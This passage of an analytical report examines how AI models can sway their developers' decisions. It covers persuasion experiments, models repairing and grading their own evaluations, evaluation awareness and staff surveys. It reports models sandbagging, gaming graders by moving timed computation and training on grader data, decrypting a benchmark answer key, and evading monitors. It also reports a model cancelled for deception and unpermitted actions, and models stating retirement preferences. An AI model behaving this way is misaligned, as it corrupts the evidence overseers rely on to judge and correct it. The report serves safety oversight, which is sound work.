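- **Code sabotage.** An attacking model tried to slip several serious bugs past a defending model and keep them in place for two simulated weeks. It won about 10% of the time against Claude 3 Opus and about 1% against the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
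- **Sandbagging**, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Anthropic trained a model to do badly on tests for dangerous capabilities, and its score fell to 36.1% of normal. Later safety training brought it back to 95.6%.
- **Undermining oversight.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet, secretly told to rate harmful conversations as harmless, lowered the scores, but a monitoring model grew more suspicious at the same time.

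Anthropic judged that minimal precautions were enough for the models of 2024. Those models are now several generations old, and later persuasion experiments have used much stronger ones.

### What the large persuasion experiments found

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their opinions afterwards with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points. Models told to pack the conversation with facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points, more than models told to use any of the psychological techniques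 tested. Giving the model information about the participant added less than a point.

Many of the models' claims were wrong. Across the whole study, 81% of claims were accurate, but when one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, its accuracy fell from 78% with other prompts to 62%. In the conditions the team estimated were most persuasive, models moved opinion by 15.9 points, and 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive.

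Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the effect of selecting a model's answers for persuasiveness. They trained a reward model to predict how far each possible reply would shift opinion, and had the chatbot send the highest-scoring one. This made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The gaps were larger between two versions of GPT-4o that, as far as the team could tell, differed only in OpenAI's later training. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. The comparison shows that a developer can release a model that is more persuasive and less accurate than the one before, though it can't show which part of the training was responsible.

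Researchers disagreed for a while about whether models persuade better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found no consistent difference, though it included few studies. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots arguing for immigration had an effect of 0.203 scale points, about 50% more than the 0.135 for a short video of a human advocate. But in the *Science* study, conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, so the conversational format alone might account for the chatbots' advantage.

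Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, removed that problem by having both humans and models persuade people through text chat. Across four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, models competed with laypeople, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it 4.6 points more. Coaching 43 of the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

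The gap closed when the researchers held a model to human length and speed. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, the model's factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods, and their sense that a speaker had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were false.

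A lab has to consider whether a model can change people's decisions as well as their beliefs. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in all. A short conversation with a model made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The conversations mainly shifted the attitudes of people who had not supported the cause, while the signatures came mainly from existing supporters. If the same holds inside a company, it would be easiest for a model to speed up an approval that an employee was already inclined to give.

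### How far this carries over to expert staff

All these participants were members of the public in paid studies. An evaluator at an AI company knows far more about models, has a professional duty to doubt them, and can run tests. But an evaluator or engineer may work with the same model for months.

Expertise probably helps people resist a model's persuasion, but the evidence is thin. In the debating experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Both groups came from a public sample, and even the better informed were hardly specialists. Experience with chatbots may not help at all. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither familiarity with language models nor trust in them changed how far people moved towards a model's position. Its confirmatory sample had 1,523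 people, though, so it could have missed a modest effect.

The ability to check matters more. Nobody can verify 37 claims about immigration in a 15-minute chat, but an engineer can run a program as often as necessary. Anthropic's business-decision test supports this, since checking was one of the ways participants discovered the sabotage. But Wen's students could also run the code, and they still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs. They had ten minutes each, and an engineer with forty changes to review may have less.

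A monitor that counts manipulative techniques, such as guilt, false urgency or threats, could miss a very persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how often it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The political experiments suggest that a long, fluent answer with a few false claims in it is a less conspicuous danger, since technical staff routinely ask for long, fluent answers.

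The effect of months of contact is largely unknown. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. So the effect of a single conversation mostly wears off, but staff talk to the model every day. Daily use also gives them many chances to notice its mistakes, such as the four errors an Anthropic employee found in Mythos Preview's tutorial. But Lemoine exchanged thousands of messages with LaMDA and ended up more convinced, so more contact doesn't always lead to more doubt.

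The experiments look worse than ordinary lab work because the researchers told their models to persuade, which a lab normally doesn't do. The results measure what a model can do when something directs it to change a person's opinion, which could be an instruction, a training reward or an aim that the developers never intended. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility of an unintended aim, and include the people who audit AI systems among those a misaligned model might try to influence.

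For questions that staff can settle by running something, then, the public results are probably an upper limit. For judgement calls, such as whether a worrying test result was a fluke, we have much less reason to expect experts to resist, because they too must weigh arguments they can't fully check. A lab could require short answers whenever it consults a model about such a decision, since that was the one measure that removed the AI's edge. The lab would lose some useful detail, but the people deciding would have fewer claims to check.

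### When the developer asks what the model wants

Lemoine had to defy his employer to put forward what he took to be LaMDA's wishes, whereas Anthropic now asks its models for theirs. It has committed to interviewing each model about its development and use when it retires the model, and to recording the answers, with particular care to document any preferences. The company has also promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use even if the public never gets to use it, for at least as long as the company exists.

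Anthropic first tried the process with Claude Sonnet 3.6. *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's account that the model was generally neutral about its retirement and asked the company to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had come to value particular models. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process. Anthropic kept it available to paying users and, because it had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, gave it an outlet for them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the original commitments as going beyond anything he had seen at other labs.

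With Opus 3, all four steps of a channel took place in the open: the model stated a preference, staff recorded it, the company made a decision, and the decision outlasted the conversation. Opus 3 was a public model, but the procedure doesn't require one. The influence was warranted if the stated preference corresponded to something the model really has, but nobody can yet test that. Training also shapes what a model says about itself. We would expect a request for more support for users from a model with a real concern for them, and equally from one that had learned which answers Anthropic's staff approve of.

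Affection for Opus 3 may also have influenced Anthropic's decisions. The company says it made several decisions specific to this model, which many researchers inside and outside Anthropic "find particularly compelling." Even the people involved would find it difficult to separate the interview's influence from that of their fondness for the model.

There is still a good case for asking models what they want. Anthropic describes preserving the weights as a small, low-cost step that keeps options open, and a written record lets other people see what the model requested and what the company did about it. Google had no such arrangement for LaMDA's supposed wishes, which reached its executives through one man who was already convinced. The risk depends on what the company is willing to grant. Giving a retired model an outlet for its reflections does little harm, even if the preference behind it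 is an artefact of training. If a model asked its developer to drop a safety test or train the next model differently, the interview alone would be a poor reason to agree.

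## How a model can shape the tests and records used to assess it

A model can affect a decision about itself without persuading anyone in conversation. The executives who decide whether to release a model, or to let more staff use it, rely mostly on evidence that other people have collected and summarized. Models now help produce much of that evidence.

### What a release decision is built from

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, three specialist teams tested versions of the model saved at different points in training and summarised their findings in a report. A fourth team reviewed and criticised the report. The report and the criticism then went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy. These two decided which safeguards the model needed. Anthropic describes the process in the model's system card, which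 presents the model and its test results.

Decision-makers in this position have four main kinds of evidence, and a model can enter into each:

| Evidence | Where models come in |
|---|---|
| Test scores | The tested model supplies the answers. It or another model may also repair the testing software and grade the results. |
| Transcripts (records of what the model did) | One model often plays the user, and another reads the record afterwards and scores it. |
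| Summaries | A model searches internal records for telling examples and drafts the descriptions. |
| Staff opinion | Staff form a view by working with the model and reading its accounts of its own work. |

People check much of this, as they did with the examples of Mythos Preview's mistakes that Claude selected. This lets them catch false examples but not omissions, because they never see the mistakes Claude passed over.

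A capable model can find weak points in the software that scores its tests. In Anthropic's tests of AI research skill, the company caught Mythos Preview using two tricks that no earlier model had used in those tests. One task measured how much the model could speed up a training program. The model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timed part only looked up the result. In a forecasting task, it found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on that data. Anthropic excluded the invalid runs, and people checked all the top-scoring runs by hand.

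Ordinary bugs distort scores too. A faulty default setting limited models to a fifth of the text they could handle, so Anthropic had to re-run Opus 4.6's tests. In a cybersecurity test, the grader marked some successful answers as failures. Test software therefore needs constant repair, and Anthropic had Opus 4.6 do much of that work for its own tests.

### Opus 4.6 repairs its own tests

Staff used Opus 4.6 extensively, through the programming tool Claude Code, to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The testing software sets up each task, runs the model, records what it does and calculates a score.

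When a model repairs a test, it can easily change the result. Suppose a test keeps failing halfway, and an engineer asks the model to find out why. The model reports that the grading program is rejecting correct answers, and loosens the grading criteria. That may be the right repair, but if the program now also accepts some wrong answers, the score will be too high. An engineer with a launch deadline may notice only that the test runs again.

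Anthropic itself disclosed the practice. In the system card, it acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the software meant to measure that model, and that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand." Anthropic says it is monitoring the risk and developing safeguards, but in that passage it doesn't say how many changes the model made or how staff reviewed them.

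Anthropic judged that the risk was not significant this time because it thinks models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

The first reason doesn't depend on this model's tests. METR accepted it, though METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) notes some tension with misbehaviour that testers had seen. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence came from tests that the model may have helped to repair, but Anthropic also watched the model in real use, examined its internal workings and brought in outside testers. Neither reason covers honest mistakes. A model with no goals can still break a test by misunderstanding it, and then explain the repair with complete confidence.

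Critics worried more about the trend in safety assessment than about Claude Opus 4.6 itself. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, collected several reactions. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, praised Anthropic for publishing so much detail but wrote that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight", and asked for independent evaluators with real authority. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous, but objected that Anthropic was judging the safety of its own model and becoming less rigorous as the stakes rose. According to thezvi, OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.3-Codex. thezvi thought releasing Opus 4.6 was probably fine, but he no longer trusted Anthropic's procedures to reveal a problem if its next major model were unsafe to release.

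Nobody has shown that Opus 4.6 biased a result in its own favour, but it had the opportunity, and the deadline gave staff a motive not to look closely. Anthropic could have removed much of the doubt by having people review every change the model made to scoring code, or by repeating a sample of the tests on software the model had never worked on.

### Models that grade other models

A simple program can check whether a number is right, but judging whether an answer was honest requires a person or a model. The alignment assessment for Opus 4.6 covered thousands of transcripts, far more than staff could read closely, so Anthropic had models read them. thezvi describes most of the system card as Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision. METR mentions tests of whether Opus 4.6, acting as a monitor, would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Claude Opus 4.5 did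 most of the grading in those tests. In June 2026, Anthropic again relied on an automated assessment when it announced that its new Mythos 5 model had a low level of misaligned behaviour.

AI graders can have the same weaknesses as human ones, such as favouring a longer answer or the first of two. They can also prefer their own work. Anthropic's researchers measure this by checking whether a Claude model rates transcripts higher when told that Claude wrote them. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, showed measurable favouritism. The effect was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Sonnet 4.6 fell between those two and Haiku.

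A bias of 0.2 points could reverse the order of two models whose average ratings differ by 0.1, though it won't turn a clear failure into a pass. Comparisons between Claude and another company's model are most at risk, because a preference for Claude raises the marks of old and new Claude models alike.

The experiment changes only the label, so it would miss a grader that recognises Claude's style without being told. That grader would favour Claude under either label, and the two ratings would match. The experiment would also miss mistakes that the grader and the tested model both overlook. This may happen without any favouritism if the two models learned from similar data by similar methods.

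Researchers who follow up only the transcripts a grader flags may never find the ones it missed. To look for sandbagging in Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its tests for dangerous capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and anything odd, and a researcher followed up those it flagged. The researchers also investigated tests on which the model's scores had dropped a lot during training. They found no explicit sandbagging, though Anthropic conceded that a check like this could easily miss a subtle case. If Sonnet 4.5 had missed a fifth of the transcripts that deserved attention, the follow-up would not have shown it. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would give at least a rough estimate of how many it missed.

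Human graders don't reliably solve this problem, as the RLHF experiment with programming students showed. It would be sensible to use both people and a model from a different developer, which is less likely to make the same mistakes as Claude.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently in ordinary use, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. Training rewards a model for output that graders score highly, so the model can learn to recognize signs that a grader is present.

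A clear example comes from BrowseComp, a test in which models search the web for obscure facts. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of a report by Anthropic, says that the company found 11 cases among 1,266 problems where the answer came from the test's own materials. In most of them, a paper or blog post had printed the answer. In two runs, though, Opus 4.6 inferred that it might be in a test, worked out which one, found the test's code online and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and ran the 11 problems again. The model still solved eight, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, but the two runs leave little doubt that it could identify a test by reasoning about it.

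Staff could reconstruct those two runs because the model had written down its suspicion, which models don't always do. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voices such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models. It also found significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded in Mythos 5, "not always verbalized." When a model doesn't write down its suspicion, researchers have to look for signs of it in the model's internal activity.

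Anthropic also tried suppressing the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and repeating some tests. Misbehaviour rose modestly, mostly because the model went along with harmful instructions more often, and results on other tests changed little. The simplest reading is that ordinary tests make the model look somewhat better behaved than it is. But the model may recognise misuse partly by noticing that a request looks artificial, in which case it would be as careful with real users as it is in tests.

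Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness was not hiding important problems in Opus 4.6, but outsiders were less sure. Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness that it could not reach a formal assessment in the time it had. METR expects models to recognise artificial test scenarios, and wanted a deeper study of how this changes their behaviour. thezvi notes that tests show each model is better than the last at secretly carrying out a side task when told to, while nobody catches one doing so on its own. At some point the record might stay clean only because the model has become too good to catch, and evaluators could not tell from the record that this had happened.

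### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much evaluation awareness takes away from a clean result. Suppose that 20% of the models a lab tests are unsafe, and that safe models pass 95% of the time. The chance that a model is unsafe, given that it passed, is

P(unsafe | pass) = P(unsafe) × P(pass | unsafe) ÷ P(pass)

where P(pass) counts everything that passes, safe or not. It is easiest to follow with 1,000 models, of which 200 are unsafe and 800 safe. Of the safe ones, 760 pass and 40 fail. The rest depends on how many unsafe models get through:

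| Unsafe models that pass | Chance a model is unsafe after a pass | Chance a model is unsafe after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (20 of 200) | 20 ÷ 780 = 2.6% | 180 ÷ 220 = 81.8% |
| 60% (120 of 200) | 120 ÷ 880 = 13.6% | 80 ÷ 120 = 66.7% |
| 95% (190 of 200) | 190 ÷ 950 = 20% | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |

In the top row, a pass cuts the risk that the model is unsafe from 20% to 2.6%. If unsafe models learn to recognise the test and 60% of them pass, a pass cuts the risk only to 13.6%. In the bottom row, unsafe models pass as often as safe ones, so a pass leaves the risk at 20%.

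When some unsafe models can pass a test, a failure remains much more reliable evidence than a pass. Even when 60% of unsafe models pass, a failure raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to about 67%. A lab that has begun to doubt its tests should therefore still act on a failure, but be more suspicious of a pass.

More tests help only if unsafe models that pass one are no more likely than other unsafe models to pass the next. If unsafe models passed two independent tests 60% of the time each, passing both would reduce the risk to about 9%. But if the models that recognise the first test also recognise the second, the risk stays close to 13.6% however many similar tests the lab adds.

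The percentages are invented, and the most important one, how often the tests catch an unsafe model, is the hardest to find out. A lab can train a model to misbehave and count how often its tests catch it, but a model that became unsafe by accident may be easier or harder to catch. The calculation still clarifies Anthropic's defence of the debugging episode. Anthropic's first reason is that its training rarely produces dangerous goals, which amounts to saying that the true starting figure is far below 20%. Its second reason is that the model passed the tests. Letting the model work on those tests could only make the pass less informative, so the defence depends mostly on the first reason.

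### Asking the staff

Companies turn to their employees' opinions when models score too high for tests to rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic's policy at the time of Opus 4.6 required further safeguards for a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Opus 4.6 scored above most of the thresholds Anthropic had set for ruling this out, so the company relied mainly on impressions of the model and a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher, even with near-term improvements to the tools around it.

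In the first round of answers, eleven people thought a replacement unlikely within three months, three thought it likely with better tools, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had either judged an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

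METR also criticised the survey's design. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% gave the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the threshold applied, and a heading over the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see." METR's own experiments had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI helps them. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard in the follow-ups, and it agreed with the company's conclusion, though largely on other evidence.

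The follow-ups were a problem even if every conversation was fair, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers suggested danger. The count could therefore move only towards safety. Anthropic did not follow up with anyone who had underrated the model, perhaps after using it only for small tasks.

By April 2026 Anthropic had a new policy with a higher threshold. A model now had to be able to replace the company's whole research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. Mythos Preview did so well on the automated research tasks that they no longer helped to show whether it met the threshold. Anthropic reports that one of the 18 people it surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and that another four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three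 months of work on its tools. Staff named weaknesses such as managing an ambiguous week-long task, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work.

This time Anthropic did not follow up with the respondents. It said it suspected the numbers would drop if it did, as they had for the previous model. This approach avoids a one-sided follow-up, but it discounts the dissenters' answers without asking about them.

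The survey supported the decision, but the main reason Anthropic gave was the Responsible Scaling Officer's impression, gained from staff, that the model was not close to replacing them. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this is hard to show outsiders, and it was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. A statistical index of its models' abilities had also begun to rise between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the researchers placed the turning point. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that human research explained them, but it could not publish the details.

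The judgement therefore depends on staff who use the model all day. Their impressions include information that no benchmark captures, such as whether the model abandons a bad plan. But the model can also skew those impressions in either direction. A fluent account of an experiment can make the model seem more independent than it was, and a model that held back on difficult work would seem safely limited. METR doubts that a small survey would reliably catch a worrying new ability. Anthropic would learn more by giving colleagues outside the lab's daily routine a set of real research tasks, with and without the model, though this would take more resources.

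### Results that stopped a release

Test results can still lead a company to act against its commercial interest. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its results in cybersecurity tests, even though the company's safety policy did not require it to. The model solved all 35 challenges in one standard set on every attempt. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred tries, whereas Mythos Preview did so reliably in a test version without some of the browser's defences. Outside testers also saw it complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours.

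If a model produces a working attack on real software, its awareness of being tested does little to weaken that evidence of its ability. The model can't fake a working attack, because other people can run it and see what happens. It can hide an ability during a test, so it may be more capable than it appeared, but not less.

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. The company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The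 News International, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) explains that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it took only actions it had permission to take, and the other tested whether it reported truthfully what it had done.

OpenAI was right to take these failures seriously, for the reason given in the table above. Either GPT-6.1 Astra didn't recognise the tests, and they showed its ordinary behaviour, or it misbehaved even though it knew it was being tested. The failures counted against the release in both cases, and OpenAI had little incentive to exaggerate them because it planned to launch within weeks.

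However, cancelling a release does not end a model's influence on its developer. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a short note on the *Journal*'s report, adds that OpenAI will use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further research.

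## How a model affects which research is done and what it finds

No AI lab can run every experiment its staff think of. Models now help staff choose which ones to run, and also help with the experiments themselves.

A model can affect a lab's research in four ways. It can propose and rank ideas, make some projects easier than others, refuse certain tasks or do them poorly, and misreport what an experiment found. Misreporting changes the findings, while the other three change which questions the lab studies and can do so even if the model has no aim of its own.

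Suppose a safety team has time for ten projects in a year. Its model suggests most of the project ideas, builds testing software in an afternoon but needs weeks of human help with theory, and declines to work on one sensitive subject. By December the team has built many tests, done little theory and dropped the sensitive subject, even though nobody chose those priorities.

### Ideas that look better on paper

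The most direct test of AI research ideas is to carry them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang gave 43 experienced researchers one idea each about language models and related technology. Nineteen ideas came from human experts and 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers did not know which kind they had. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

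The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. Expert reviewers then scored the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Other reviewers had already scored the same ideas before the researchers ran the experiments.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9, 4.9 | 5.8, 4.7 |
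| Excitement | 4.4, 4.5 | 5.7, 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8, 4.8 | 6.0, 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6, 4.0 | 5.4, 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure when judged as written proposals, but lower once the experiments were done. With only 43 projects, the final differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts once, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is. AI ideas that had looked more exciting as proposals tended to produce less exciting projects. A lab choosing from the written proposals would have backed too many of the model's ideas, and would have discovered the mistake only after about a hundred hours of work on each.

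*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most of them small or cheap. The models read the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals' ideas matched those in the human papers only 18% as much as the human papers' ideas matched one another.

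Work that differs from other people's isn't necessarily worse, so eleven reviewers also judged 192 proposals and papers blind. The proposals scored nearly as well as the papers on presentation (58 out of 100 against 63) but much worse on expected success (50 against 71). Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were mostly weak ideas rather than opportunities everyone else had missed. The comparison favors the papers, because people's worst ideas seldom become papers. Nobody carried out the proposals, so their expected success is only the reviewers' guess.

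The models were much better at finding a problem than a way to solve it. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) similarly found that automated researchers agreed with the human authors on 24% of points about the broad problem, but only 5% of points about the specific gap, the motivation or the method. Staff who see that a model has picked a sensible problem may therefore trust its method more than they should.

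None of these studies tested a lab's strongest unreleased models. Those may well do better, given that an unreleased OpenAI model devised the PowerCool training schedule.

### How good ideas can still tilt an agenda

A model may keep proposing the same kind of idea, even if every idea is sound. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers, identified the earlier work each had built on, and asked nine models to propose a new idea from that same work. About 12% of the human ideas set out to connect separate strands of research, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model.

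If a team took half its projects from such a model, without regard to type, 30% to 38% of its projects would be of this connecting kind. Human papers focus more on explaining results, measuring things and finding overlooked risks. Such work is how a safety team learns that something is wrong, and a lab that relied on a model for ideas might do less of it without noticing.

Asking several models may not restore the variety. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 AI-generated ideas across 12 scientific fields. The ideas were 7.5% less varied than human papers in the same areas and stayed closer to the papers the models had started from, although the models had been told to produce novel ideas. Ideas from different models were also more alike than the human papers. However, four of the five models were fairly small, and mathematics was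 an exception to the lack of variety.

### Ranking experiments before anyone runs them

A lab can also have a model choose the most promising research ideas from a list. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were no more accurate than guessing when asked which of two research ideas would do better. A system built for this task got 63.6% right on a set of 35 ideas that researchers had carried out.

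Newer models do well on a narrower task. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used records of more than 2,600 real experiments to test how well Claude Opus 5 could predict how particular changes would affect the training or running of a model. Its rankings scored an average of 0.51 when it used general knowledge and 0.77 once it had seen past results from the same set-up, where 1 is a perfect match with the true ranking and 0 is no relation. When it chose three experiments out of sixteen, seeing past results cut the loss from missing the best one by 58% on average.

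This is warranted influence, since staff can compare the model's predictions with the outcomes, but only for the experiments they run. Wang and colleagues had results for all sixteen candidates, whereas a lab that runs three never learns how the other thirteen would have turned out. If the model underrates some kind of safety experiment, the lab won't run it and won't get the result that would correct the mistake. The lab could run one randomly chosen low-ranked candidate in each round, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a random project to check an oracle's choice.

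### Work that gets done because it is cheap

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it (Anthropic, 2025). They used Claude in about 59% of their work, so this is roughly 16% of all their work. The figure is approximate because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered answers only in bands of 20 percentage points.

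Much of the extra work was modest, such as documentation, small repairs and interactive displays of data, but some of it was research. The pre-training team, which helps to train Claude, used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments. This is the closest the public record comes to showing a model changing its own developer's research programme. Anthropic does not say what the experiments were about or whether any changed a decision.

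Staff said they kept strategy and matters of "taste" for themselves, and gave Claude tasks that were boring or easy to check. That division was already shifting, with design and planning rising from 1% to 9.9% of Claude Code use in six months. Staff had also begun to ask Claude first when they had questions they used to put to colleagues, so a researcher could go further with an idea before anyone else had a chance to object. The survey was not anonymous, and keen users were probably more likely to answer it.

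A calculation in a note by METR (2026) shows how speeding up one task can change the mix of work people produce. An engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes. A document takes one hour and a code change takes five, so the day yields 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change. If AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour, the same day yields 4 of each. The engineer still divides the day equally but now produces one document per code change instead of five.

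The gain in productivity depends on how one counts it:

- The old day's output now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, a gain of 67%.
- The new day's output would have taken 24 hours without AI, a gain of 200%.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises from 1.79 to 4, a gain of 124%.

When people say how much faster they work, they usually have the new tasks in mind, so they give something like the 200% figure. The gap between speed and value widens if they take on tasks only because AI has made them quick, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks".

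In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. We would expect such a gap if people were shifting to quick, less valuable tasks, although METR had expected a larger one.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR could inspect the public work of two respondents who had reported gains of at least tenfold, and was confident that both had overstated them. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged their productivity gains before. METR (2026) analyzed sessions from seven staff members and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on tasks done with Claude Code, but thought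 the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

The same difficulty arises in measuring how much time AI saves OpenAI's engineers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how long code by 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken to write without AI. Epoch treats this estimate as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

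### When developers thought they were faster

METR's doubts about self-reports come from its own experiment. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. AI made them 19% slower. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

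That result is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that later models might well speed people up. In a follow-up study that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many programmers refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

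One participant in METR's study finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. This spoiled METR's measurement, but it is good evidence about how AI affects choice of work, because access to AI determined whether that person completed a task at all.

A team that overestimates how much time AI saves can plan more work than it can finish. Suppose a team has 100 hours for jobs that each take 10 hours without AI. With the first trial's numbers, it would expect each job to take 8 hours with AI and plan twelve. If each job really took 11.9 hours, it would finish eight, two fewer than without AI.

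The same belief can make the team choose the wrong project. Suppose two projects would each take 10 hours without AI. One is worth 10 points, and AI can't help with it. The other is worth 9 points, and the team expects AI to cut it to 8 hours. The team picks the second project because it expects 1.13 points per hour instead of 1.00. The project actually takes 11.9 hours and yields 0.76 points per hour. The team still believes that AI saved it time, so it will probably make the same choice again.

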